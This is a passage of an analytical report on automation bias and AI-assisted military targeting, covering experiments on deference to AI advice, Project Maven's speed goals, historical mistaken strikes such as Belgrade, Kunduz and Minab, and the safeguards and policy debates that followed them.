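Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

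Harder rounds, which gave people less time or hid more of the aircraft, raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points for AI advice and 4.1 points for human advice. So people relied more on both AI and human advice when the task was harder.

A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because about half the advice was correct. Many participants were also close to guessing. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where chance would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The study is therefore a better measure of how readily people defer to advice than of how often they abandon a sound judgement.

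### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The margins of error are wide (4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the public) but do not overlap. The paper's unadjusted rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower, apparently because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

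The cadets also responded sensibly to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference.

Kahn and colleagues think military training probably explains the cadets' better results, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and many people had used AI tools for the first time in between. The cadets may also have taken an aircraft identification task more seriously than the public did.

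The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. The number of rounds suggests otherwise. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so the expected number of rounds with AI advice is

$$236 \times 5 \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 524$$

The paper's total is 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, so such rounds probably make up most of the 45 per cent.

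The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore has little bearing on staff who wait for a warning that never comes. Training may not be enough to prevent errors of commission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

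### How close is the experiment to a strike decision?

The task partly resembles air defence. Crews on the Vincennes, at the Patriot batteries and on the Gettysburg all had to decide quickly whether an aircraft was hostile, and fairly junior people did much of the work. The task is less like reviewing a target folder. In the easier rounds the evidence was in the picture, and participants only had to look carefully and trust their eyes. A reviewer of the Belgrade or Minab target could have studied the folder all day without finding the mistake, unless it contained a recent, clear picture of the site.

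The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly use such an unreliable tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system. This fits the Belgrade reviewers' trust in their procedures. Reviewers using a dependable system might therefore accept its rare mistakes more often than the cadets did.

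The 8.3 per cent figure is not a forecast of how often officers would approve a wrong target. Participants worked alone, and nobody died if they were wrong. Real stakes could push the results either way, since fear of killing civilians makes people careful and fear of an incoming missile makes them hurry. Military staff also follow orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the senior officers who wrote them are at fault. Hawley's account of how the Army trained its Patriot crews fits that description.

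### British and American shifts in 2003

The American Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe compared real shifts in his 2003 study *The Evolution of Time Sensitive Targeting*. He had worked in the air operations centre that ran the strikes during the invasion of Iraq. British officers held some of the leading posts there. Kometer, for example, lists a Royal Air Force wing commander as assistant chief of the cell that handled urgent targets.

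Artificial Bureaucracy summarises Fyfe's finding that American leaders pressed ahead, while the British stopped to reconsider the risks and benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe credited the British with "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic operation. He recorded no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on British-led shifts, and wrote that the British officer in charge often kept the operation from moving too fast.

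This is the only direct comparison of faster and slower reviewers in any of these wars, but it cannot show that caution caused the better record, because British officers also worked under tighter rules of engagement. If those rules excluded the riskiest targets, the British shifts would have done less harm even if they reviewed the remaining targets no better.

The work may also have differed from shift to shift. *The RAF's Experience of Command and Control in Operation TELIC* lists five offensive tasks for the air commander, including hunting missile launchers in western Iraq and attacking the regime. A shift looking for launchers in the desert had few civilians near its targets, unlike one bombing houses in Baghdad.

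The numbers were also small. Suppose that the cell made three serious mistakes during the whole invasion, and that British officers led a third of the shifts. If the mistakes fell at random, the chance that none of them happened on a British shift is

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.30$$

The British would then have had a nearly one-in-three chance of a perfect record by luck alone. These figures are invented, but the Air Force counted only 156 attacks on time-sensitive targets during the invasion, so the real numbers cannot have been large.

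The staff also could not see all the harm they did, because damage assessment had largely broken down. "No significant collateral damage" may partly mean that nobody had reported any. The times a British officer held back a strike are better evidence than the lack of reported damage, because Fyfe could see or hear about them. It would help to know how many of those targets turned out to be wrong, and how many real ones escaped during the delay.

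### Scarlet Dragon and a thousand decisions an hour

In 2020 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the first was a tabletop game in a basement at Fort Bragg, and more than ten rounds later the exercises involved live fire across several states. Engineers from Palantir and other contractors worked alongside the soldiers.

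The best-known claim from Scarlet Dragon is that about 20 soldiers with Maven matched the work of some 2,000 people in 2003. It comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of CSET, and later authors differ in how they describe the 2,000. In Artificial Bureaucracy, they are everyone who worked on targeting for the whole theatre of war. Kahn and colleagues describe them as support staff for the cell that handled urgent targets. Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100. Since 2,000 divided by 20 is 100, that figure may describe the saving in staff instead.

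The comparison is between an exercise and a war. The organisers of an exercise usually know what each target really is, so they are well placed to count mistakes. But the published claims cover the number of people and the amount of work, not the error rate.

By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. That is one every

$$\frac{3{,}600\ \text{seconds}}{1{,}000} = 3.6\ \text{seconds}$$

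for the team as a whole. If 20 people work in parallel on separate targets, each has 20 × 3.6 = 72 seconds per decision. If two people have to look at every target, the average falls to 36 seconds each.

If 20 people review 1,000 targets an hour, each reviewer has 72 seconds per target. That might be enough to read a short summary and look at a picture, but it is probably too little to compare satellite images from different years or find out who uses a building now. If those checks took ten minutes per target, 20 people could review 120 targets an hour, and reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 167 people.

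What counts as a decision is also unclear. Artificial Bureaucracy cites an Army Times article with a headline about small teams "probing" 1,000 targets an hour. Probing could include glancing at an object and dismissing it, which takes much less time than approving a strike.

The figure of 1,000 an hour is a goal, and nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, suggests that American forces reached the goal there. Its evidence is a remark by Admiral Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, that processes which once took hours or days now took seconds. But Cooper was describing processes in general, and a computer can gather the files on a target in seconds even if an officer then spends an hour reading them.

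American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, an average of 42 an hour. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, or a little over 300 a day. These rates are far below the goal, but they measure strikes rather than reviews. Staff had also prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, so the rates cannot show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

Bode and Watts consider knowledge of the system necessary for real human control, and training can provide it. But a soldier with 72 seconds for each target would also have to understand the situation and question the machine's conclusion in that time.

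A common safeguard is to require a person to approve each action. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, recommends this over only letting an operator intervene, because it keeps the operator engaged. It makes an exception for situations with almost no time. But approval can become a formality even when nobody is under attack, as the Israeli officer known as B. said of his 20-second checks.

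### Baker's case against compression

Kevin Baker, who writes Artificial Bureaucracy, argues that compressing the targeting process removes the judgement that catches errors. His example is Fyfe's British officers, whose caution, in his view, caught mistakes. Anyone who measured only speed would have recorded that caution as a delay.

The argument draws on the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used "friction" to mean the uncertainty and contradiction that upset every plan. Officers develop judgement by working through conflicting reports, which takes time. If they have less time, fewer people notice that the reports conflict.

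Baker sees the same problem in Palantir's plans for organisations. Alex Karp, the company's chief executive, admires how bees share what their scouts find without weekly reports or presentations to senior leaders. Baker answers that meetings and reports gave people a chance to say that a case did not fit the rules. Maven shows the stages of approval as columns on a screen, and targets move across them from left to right. Baker thinks such a system keeps the rules but removes the chance to question them.

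Several cases support him. Haste reportedly prevented a proper estimate of civilian harm at al-Mansur and led commanders to skip rechecks in Iran. The Patriot officers who spared Nathan White's wingman, by contrast, took a moment to look at the flight data.

The slower cases are harder for Baker to explain. The Belgrade reviewers had about three weeks and the gunship crew in Kunduz had more than an hour, but neither group caught the mistake. Baker writes that nobody was going to look up the Minab school at a thousand decisions an hour. But he also quotes a former defence official who pointed out that the building had been on a target list for years. Anyone who reviewed the site in that time could have searched for it online.

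Baker also says the 2003 leadership strikes happened too fast for anyone to discover that they were hitting the wrong buildings. A slower pace would not have revealed this, because no one could tell from pictures of a crater who had died in it.

Jon Lindsay's research on special operations targeting in Iraq found that staff had more ways to build up a target folder than to check it, and they became less willing to question a target as its folder grew. This is good evidence that organisations can lose the habit of doubting, but these staff were using PowerPoint slides, so it happened without anything like Maven's speed. Besides time, reviewers need a reason to question a target and a source of information other than its folder.

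### What happens to the time automation saves

Maven's supporters expected it to give analysts more time to think. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project in its early years, said that analysts were spending 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks such as watching drone video. Staff also had to copy information by hand between separate systems, which takes very little judgement and risks a mistake each time. Baker gives too little weight to the benefits of automating such work.

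Whether analysts spend the saved time on checking depends on how many targets commanders ask for. Suppose an analyst handles 20 targets in ten hours. Each takes 30 minutes, with 24 spent on routine work (Shanahan's 80 per cent) and 6 on judgement. Software then cuts the routine work to 4 minutes per target.

| Targets in ten hours | Routine work per target | Judgement per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20, before automation | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
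| 20, with automation | 4 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 60, with automation | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100, with automation | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

If the number of targets stays the same, the software gives the analyst more than four times as long to think about each one. If the number triples, the analyst has no more time to think about each target than before the software arrived, and if it increases fivefold, the analyst has less.

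The public claims about Scarlet Dragon are about using fewer people and making more decisions, both of which use up the time that Maven saves. UK Defence Journal describes a report on British targeting that questions such goals, including a set number of targets in a set time. CENTCOM entered the war with Iran with a much smaller civilian-harm team than it once had. This suggests that the American military used much of the saved time to strike more targets with fewer staff, although only records of how long reviewers spent on each target could confirm it.

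Software could also help by choosing which targets need a longer look. Twenty people have a combined 72,000 seconds in an hour, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. If the software flags 50 targets and each of those gets ten minutes, the other 950 can still get about 44 seconds each. This would use the staff's time better than giving every target 72 seconds, provided the software flags the right 50. A bad record that it misses would get less attention than before, and reviewers might take the missing flag as a sign that the record was sound, a kind of error the cadet experiment did not measure.

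Flags also work only if commanders hold back the targets that carry them, which they reportedly failed to do in Iran.

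## Did safeguards adopted after these cases work?

The American military changed its procedures after most of its well-known targeting errors, but no published figures seem to show that any of the changes made errors less common. Later cases offer some indirect evidence of whether the changes worked. The fixes that followed the Belgrade and Kunduz strikes were sensible but narrow, and the changes to Patriot only partly worked. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm was much broader, but it lost most of its staff before anyone could judge its results.

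| Error | Remedy | Carried out? | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | People who know the city review and sign each target package | The CIA's director announced it; later use is unclear | None published |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Air Force approval before firing; later, more checks and lessons in doubting the computer | Yes, but training stayed short | No more friendly losses to Patriot in that war; similar errors in later tests |
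| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | No-strike list loaded onto aircraft before take-off | Yes | None published |
| Kabul family, 2021 | The 2022 civilian-harm plan | Partly, until the cuts of 2025 | None that isolates the plan |

### Protected sites after Belgrade and Kunduz

A reviewer who knew Belgrade would have given the planners the independent source they lacked. But Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, had warned that this remedy would be hard to apply in a large war like the one in Iran, which had more than 1,000 targets on its first day. The published accounts of the Minab review don't mention anyone who knew the city.

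Embassies are also among the easiest sites to protect. A capital has a limited number of them, their addresses are public, and their governments want people to find them. An international charity can also report where its hospital is, as MSF did when it sent coordinates to several headquarters during the fighting in Kunduz. The head of an Iranian primary school has no contact in the American military and might not dare to use one. Perfect embassy records would do little for the far larger number of protected buildings whose owners never report them.

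Loading the no-strike list onto aircraft would have let the gunship's crew in Kunduz check directly whether the compound they were watching was on it. But someone still has to make that check, and the crew had already set aside coordinates that contradicted their first choice. Having the list on board also doesn't correct errors in it, and a cruise missile like those that hit the Minab school has no crew to consult it.

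ProPublica describes three disasters in American operations during one week of March 2017. A drone attack killed about 50 people at a mosque in Syria, another strike killed 40 in a Syrian school full of displaced families, and a bombing in Mosul brought down a building on more than 100. No-strike lists exist to protect sites such as mosques and schools. It is unclear whether these two were on the list or whether the aircraft carried it, so the strikes don't prove that the safeguard failed.

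### Patriot's firing rules

If Hawley's account of Nathan White's death is right, the order to keep Patriot launchers on standby, given in response to the first shootdown, may have contributed to the second.

After that, batteries needed an Air Force controller's approval to fire, and Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in the war. This could have been luck. Two shootdowns in 14 days suggest about 2.3 more in the remaining 16 days of a 30-day campaign, if the rate stayed the same. The chance of having none is then

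$$e^{-2.3} \approx 0.10$$

or about one in ten. Luck is therefore not the likeliest explanation, but two events are a poor basis for estimating a rate. The soldiers who shot White down had also stopped trusting their screen by the next day, and that kind of distrust may have protected pilots as much as the new rule did.

Hawley reports that similar errors persisted in tests after the Army's later changes. This discouraging result is the closest thing to a measurement of how well any of these remedies worked. There seem to be no public figures on how often Patriot's current software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

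### The 2022 civilian-harm plan

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan grew out of a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered during the first Trump administration. According to ProPublica, the Kabul drone strike and a New York Times series on deaths from American air strikes persuaded Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, to act. Under the plan, staff would map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack, then assess reports of harm afterwards and use the findings in training.

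Around 200 people worked on the plan, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. Crootof says about 166 people were hired, a figure that may exclude existing staff. Some joined regional commands and special operations headquarters. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked at the centre, said Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered detailed reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and used them to require changes.

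Current and former officials told ProPublica that the plan would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year. They may be right, but some of them had worked on the plan. The Stimson Center, a think tank, found that some of the new policies were hard for outsiders to monitor. Critics argued that the law of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight might make commanders hesitate. Nobody seems to have published data that would test either view.

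The Minab record is a problem for the plan's defenders. The building was already a school when the plan began in August 2022, but the database still listed it as a naval facility when the cuts started in early 2025. Bryant himself has said the staff knew the no-strike list was out of date. Former staff reasonably answer that preparations for a war with Iran would have prompted a new check of the list for that country. Checking one country before a war is a much smaller job than keeping the list current for the whole world, but it would have protected the school only if commanders had waited for the results.

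Former staff told ProPublica in March 2026 that about 90 per cent of the programme was gone and that most commands had no more than one adviser. CENTCOM refilled "a handful" of its posts for the war with Iran. The Pentagon cannot formally close the centre without Congress's approval, but Bryant said it has no "mission or mandate or budget". Several of the administration's nominees had supported the work at their confirmation hearings.

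The Straits Times reported that CENTCOM met with technical experts and some foreign allies in October 2026 for a symposium on reducing civilian harm. A CENTCOM spokesman said the event reflected Admiral Cooper's commitment to the issue. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has rebuilt the staff needed to apply the experts' recommendations.

### How often is misidentification to blame?

Researchers cited by Crootof studied more than 2,000 incidents and concluded that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The other half would include cases in which forces struck a real enemy and killed people nearby. If the researchers are right, better collateral damage estimates can address only part of the problem, because the software does not count a person as a civilian if the staff think he is the enemy.

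The figure measures incidents rather than deaths, and one mistaken strike on a crowded building can kill more people than twenty others. It also depends on the military recognising that it has harmed civilians. Bryant said that every command first responds to a report of civilian deaths with "No, we didn't kill civilians". The RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Pentagon, found that military leaders too often dismissed such reports during the battle for Raqqa in Syria.

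In September 2025 the American military announced that it had attacked a weapons dealer for the Islamist group al-Shabaab in Somalia. Villagers said the missile had killed Omar Abdullahi, an elder who settled disputes between clans. The military gave no details, citing operational security, so the case could count as a successful strike in one set of records and as a misidentification in another.

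Undercounting probably hides misidentification more than other errors. When a bomb hits a real fighter and also kills his neighbour, staff at least know that somebody lived next door. When they mistake a farmer for a fighter, their own records show a dead fighter. Suppose that 100 strikes harm civilians and that half of them are misidentifications. If the military recognises 80 per cent of the harm to bystanders but only 30 per cent of the misidentifications, the share of misidentifications in its files is

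$$\frac{50 \times 0.3}{50 \times 0.3 + 50 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27$$

or 27 per cent instead of 50. The percentages are invented, but any review based on the Pentagon's casualty files, including the New York Times work on Iraq and Syria, has to allow for this kind of gap. Visiting the places that aircraft hit is one way to find out how large it is.

Even an accurate figure for the share of harmful incidents caused by misidentification would not show how often strikes hit the wrong person. If misidentification caused half of 200 harmful incidents, the error rate would be 1 per cent across 10,000 strikes but 10 per cent across 1,000. To compare two periods, researchers need the number of strikes as well as the number of mistakes.

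Monitoring groups counted 21 American strikes and 189 deaths in Somalia in 2024. In the first year of Trump's second term, they counted at least 125 strikes and up to 359 deaths, according to ProPublica. Total deaths almost doubled, while deaths per strike fell from 9 to about 3. These figures do not separate civilians from militants, so they cannot show whether the campaign became more dangerous to civilians or more careful to avoid harming them.

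The best-known cases are also a biased sample. China and MSF could demand explanations for the strikes on the embassy and the hospital, and Ahmadi, the driver killed in Kabul, worked for an American aid organisation. Abdullahi's family had much less influence in Washington. The best-known errors may therefore be better documented but not typical, and safeguards designed around them may miss more common errors.

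Studying only failures also hides the errors that safeguards prevent. If reviewers stop 95 of every 100 bad targets, the public sees only the five that got through. Measuring a safeguard properly would require a record of near misses, including how each was discovered, and of the good targets that reviewers rejected by mistake.

### Could AI catch the next bad record?

Software ought to catch errors like the one at the Minab school. ProPublica reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. A program that compared each target's coordinates with public maps could have found the contradiction in seconds, without the fatigue a human reviewer might feel by the nine-hundredth target. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for such a system, which would send anomalies to a person for review. The 2022 plan had called for AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians.

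Comparing records with outside sources could also take less staff time than flagging every old record. The table assumes that ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, that both methods find nine of them, and that a person needs two hours to check each flag.

| Method | Wrong targets flagged | Sound targets flagged | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every record above a certain age | 9 | 590 | 1,198 |
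| Flag records that contradict a public map | 9 | 50 | 118 |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest why commanders might override a warning about old intelligence when it covers hundreds of targets and nearly all of them are valid. A flag that identifies a building as a possible school gives commanders a specific reason to stop, which the CIA officer who phoned Naples about the Belgrade target could not provide.

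The check can fail because public maps can be wrong or blank, and an enemy who knew about it could label a barracks as a school. Crootof describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise them, some by somersaulting and some by hiding under a cardboard box. Editing a public map takes less effort than these tricks. Software should therefore flag possible problems with a target and leave the decision to a person.

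Cross-checking software would address only some of the historical errors. It might have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, whose correct address was in the phone book. In Kunduz the coordinates were right, so the software would have had to check where the crew's sensors were pointing. Checking the target against a map would not have helped in Kabul or in the 2003 strikes on Iraqi leaders, because the planners knew they were bombing houses but were wrong about who was in them.

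Even among stored records, software can compare only the sources it can access. An AI system with access only to the target database would also have missed the analyst's 2019 note about Minab. Adding a language model therefore depends on connecting MIDB, its successor MARS and the other intelligence databases.

Someone must also follow up on the flags. Jack Shanahan, the general who once ran Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for the jobs as early as 2017. He saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, and having more software would not excuse that failure.

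The hardest requirement is that a warning be able to stop a strike. In Iran the warnings reportedly reached senior commanders, who approved the targets anyway. A stronger system would block a strike on a flagged target until a named officer had examined the contradiction and recorded a reason for going ahead. The delay could let a missile launcher escape, so the rule would suit fixed buildings better than mobile weapons. Without some rule of this kind, better error detection would mostly help later inquiries rather than prevent mistaken strikes.

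The Pentagon may also struggle to tell whether such software keeps working. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

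### Rules for autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons is changing, though it may not cover the kind of error that occurred in Minab. The main document since January 2023 has been Directive 3000.09. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, says its purpose is to ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area and allow someone to stop them. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

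On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether Hegseth met the 3 September deadline. Gallego worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to use their judgement.

The Pentagon had already revised its general targeting doctrine in April but did not publish the new version. Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV republished its article as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm and a call for clear ethical guidelines, but not the guidelines themselves. Because only the 2018 edition is public,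 outsiders cannot tell whether target vetting is still optional.

A defence official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is stronger than the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels" of judgement. The official's description would also have been true of Minab, where people approved the target at several stages.

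A Senate committee has proposed firmer rules that would require autonomous systems to let operators intervene and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which researchers need to measure how well a safeguard works. But the rules might not cover an old database entry that people used to plan a conventional missile strike. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check the systems, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

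Hegseth wants a new command for autonomous warfare. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes it as still a concept, with a target date of October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that in early December the Pentagon set milestones for creating the command, although support in the annual defence bill looked weak.

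### Crootof's case against the Pentagon

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that the Pentagon's deeply flawed way of choosing targets is to blame for Minab, not the use of AI in the kill chain. The Pentagon knew the common causes of error, and its 2022 plan included ways to reduce them. It then scrapped the plan, so she holds it responsible for mistakes it could have prevented.

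Crootof doesn't expect companies to fill the gap. Contractors want to sell their products and usually don't pay for harm caused by defects. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Crootof sees the label as a warning to other firms that might object.

Reporting since her article appeared in April has mostly strengthened her case, especially the claim that commanders overrode warnings for the sake of speed. Her history is less reliable. A person labelled Flight 655 as a fighter, though she writes that Aegis did and that the Vincennes crew deferred to it. She also assumes that the 2022 plan would have worked, which nobody has shown. Palantir, the supplier, may deserve some criticism too, since it added a check for doubtful intelligence only after the strike, but the Pentagon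 writes the contracts and could have demanded that check earlier.

Crootof's most original point is that if nobody intended to hit a school, there may be no war crime to prosecute, and no court is obliged to compensate the families. She proposes a system of compensation for accidents in war, partly to give armed forces a reason to avoid them. The payments would have to be much larger than in the past, because at past rates paying for accidents is far cheaper than preventing them. After Kunduz, the American government offered $6,000 to the family of each person killed, or $252,000 for 42 deaths. By comparison, a former adviser on the 2022 plan told ProPublica that its budget was $7 million.

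### The Minab report in Congress

Publishing the Minab investigation would put some pressure on the Pentagon even without a change in the law. In March the White House promised to release the full report, and its spokeswoman said Trump would accept the findings whatever they were (Dawn, *US Department of War will release full investigation into Minab school killing*). In June senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he released the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July 25 Democratic senators also asked him for a plan listing "specific corrective actions" (Common Dreams, *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School*, 2026).

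The provisions that would compel release are in the annual defence bills. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) records that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains that Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest at the war with Iran. This also delayed provisions that would help compel release of the report they were demanding.

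Negotiators were still working on a compromise in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again. Jack Reed, who helped write the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, is in line to lead its armed services committee.

The administration might not produce the report even if a law required it. War on the Rocks notes that the administration has refused to follow some of Congress's instructions, and that Congress can respond only through funding, oversight or impeachment. A fixed calendar deadline, with money withheld if it is missed, would be harder to avoid than the House bill's deadline of 30 days from completion.
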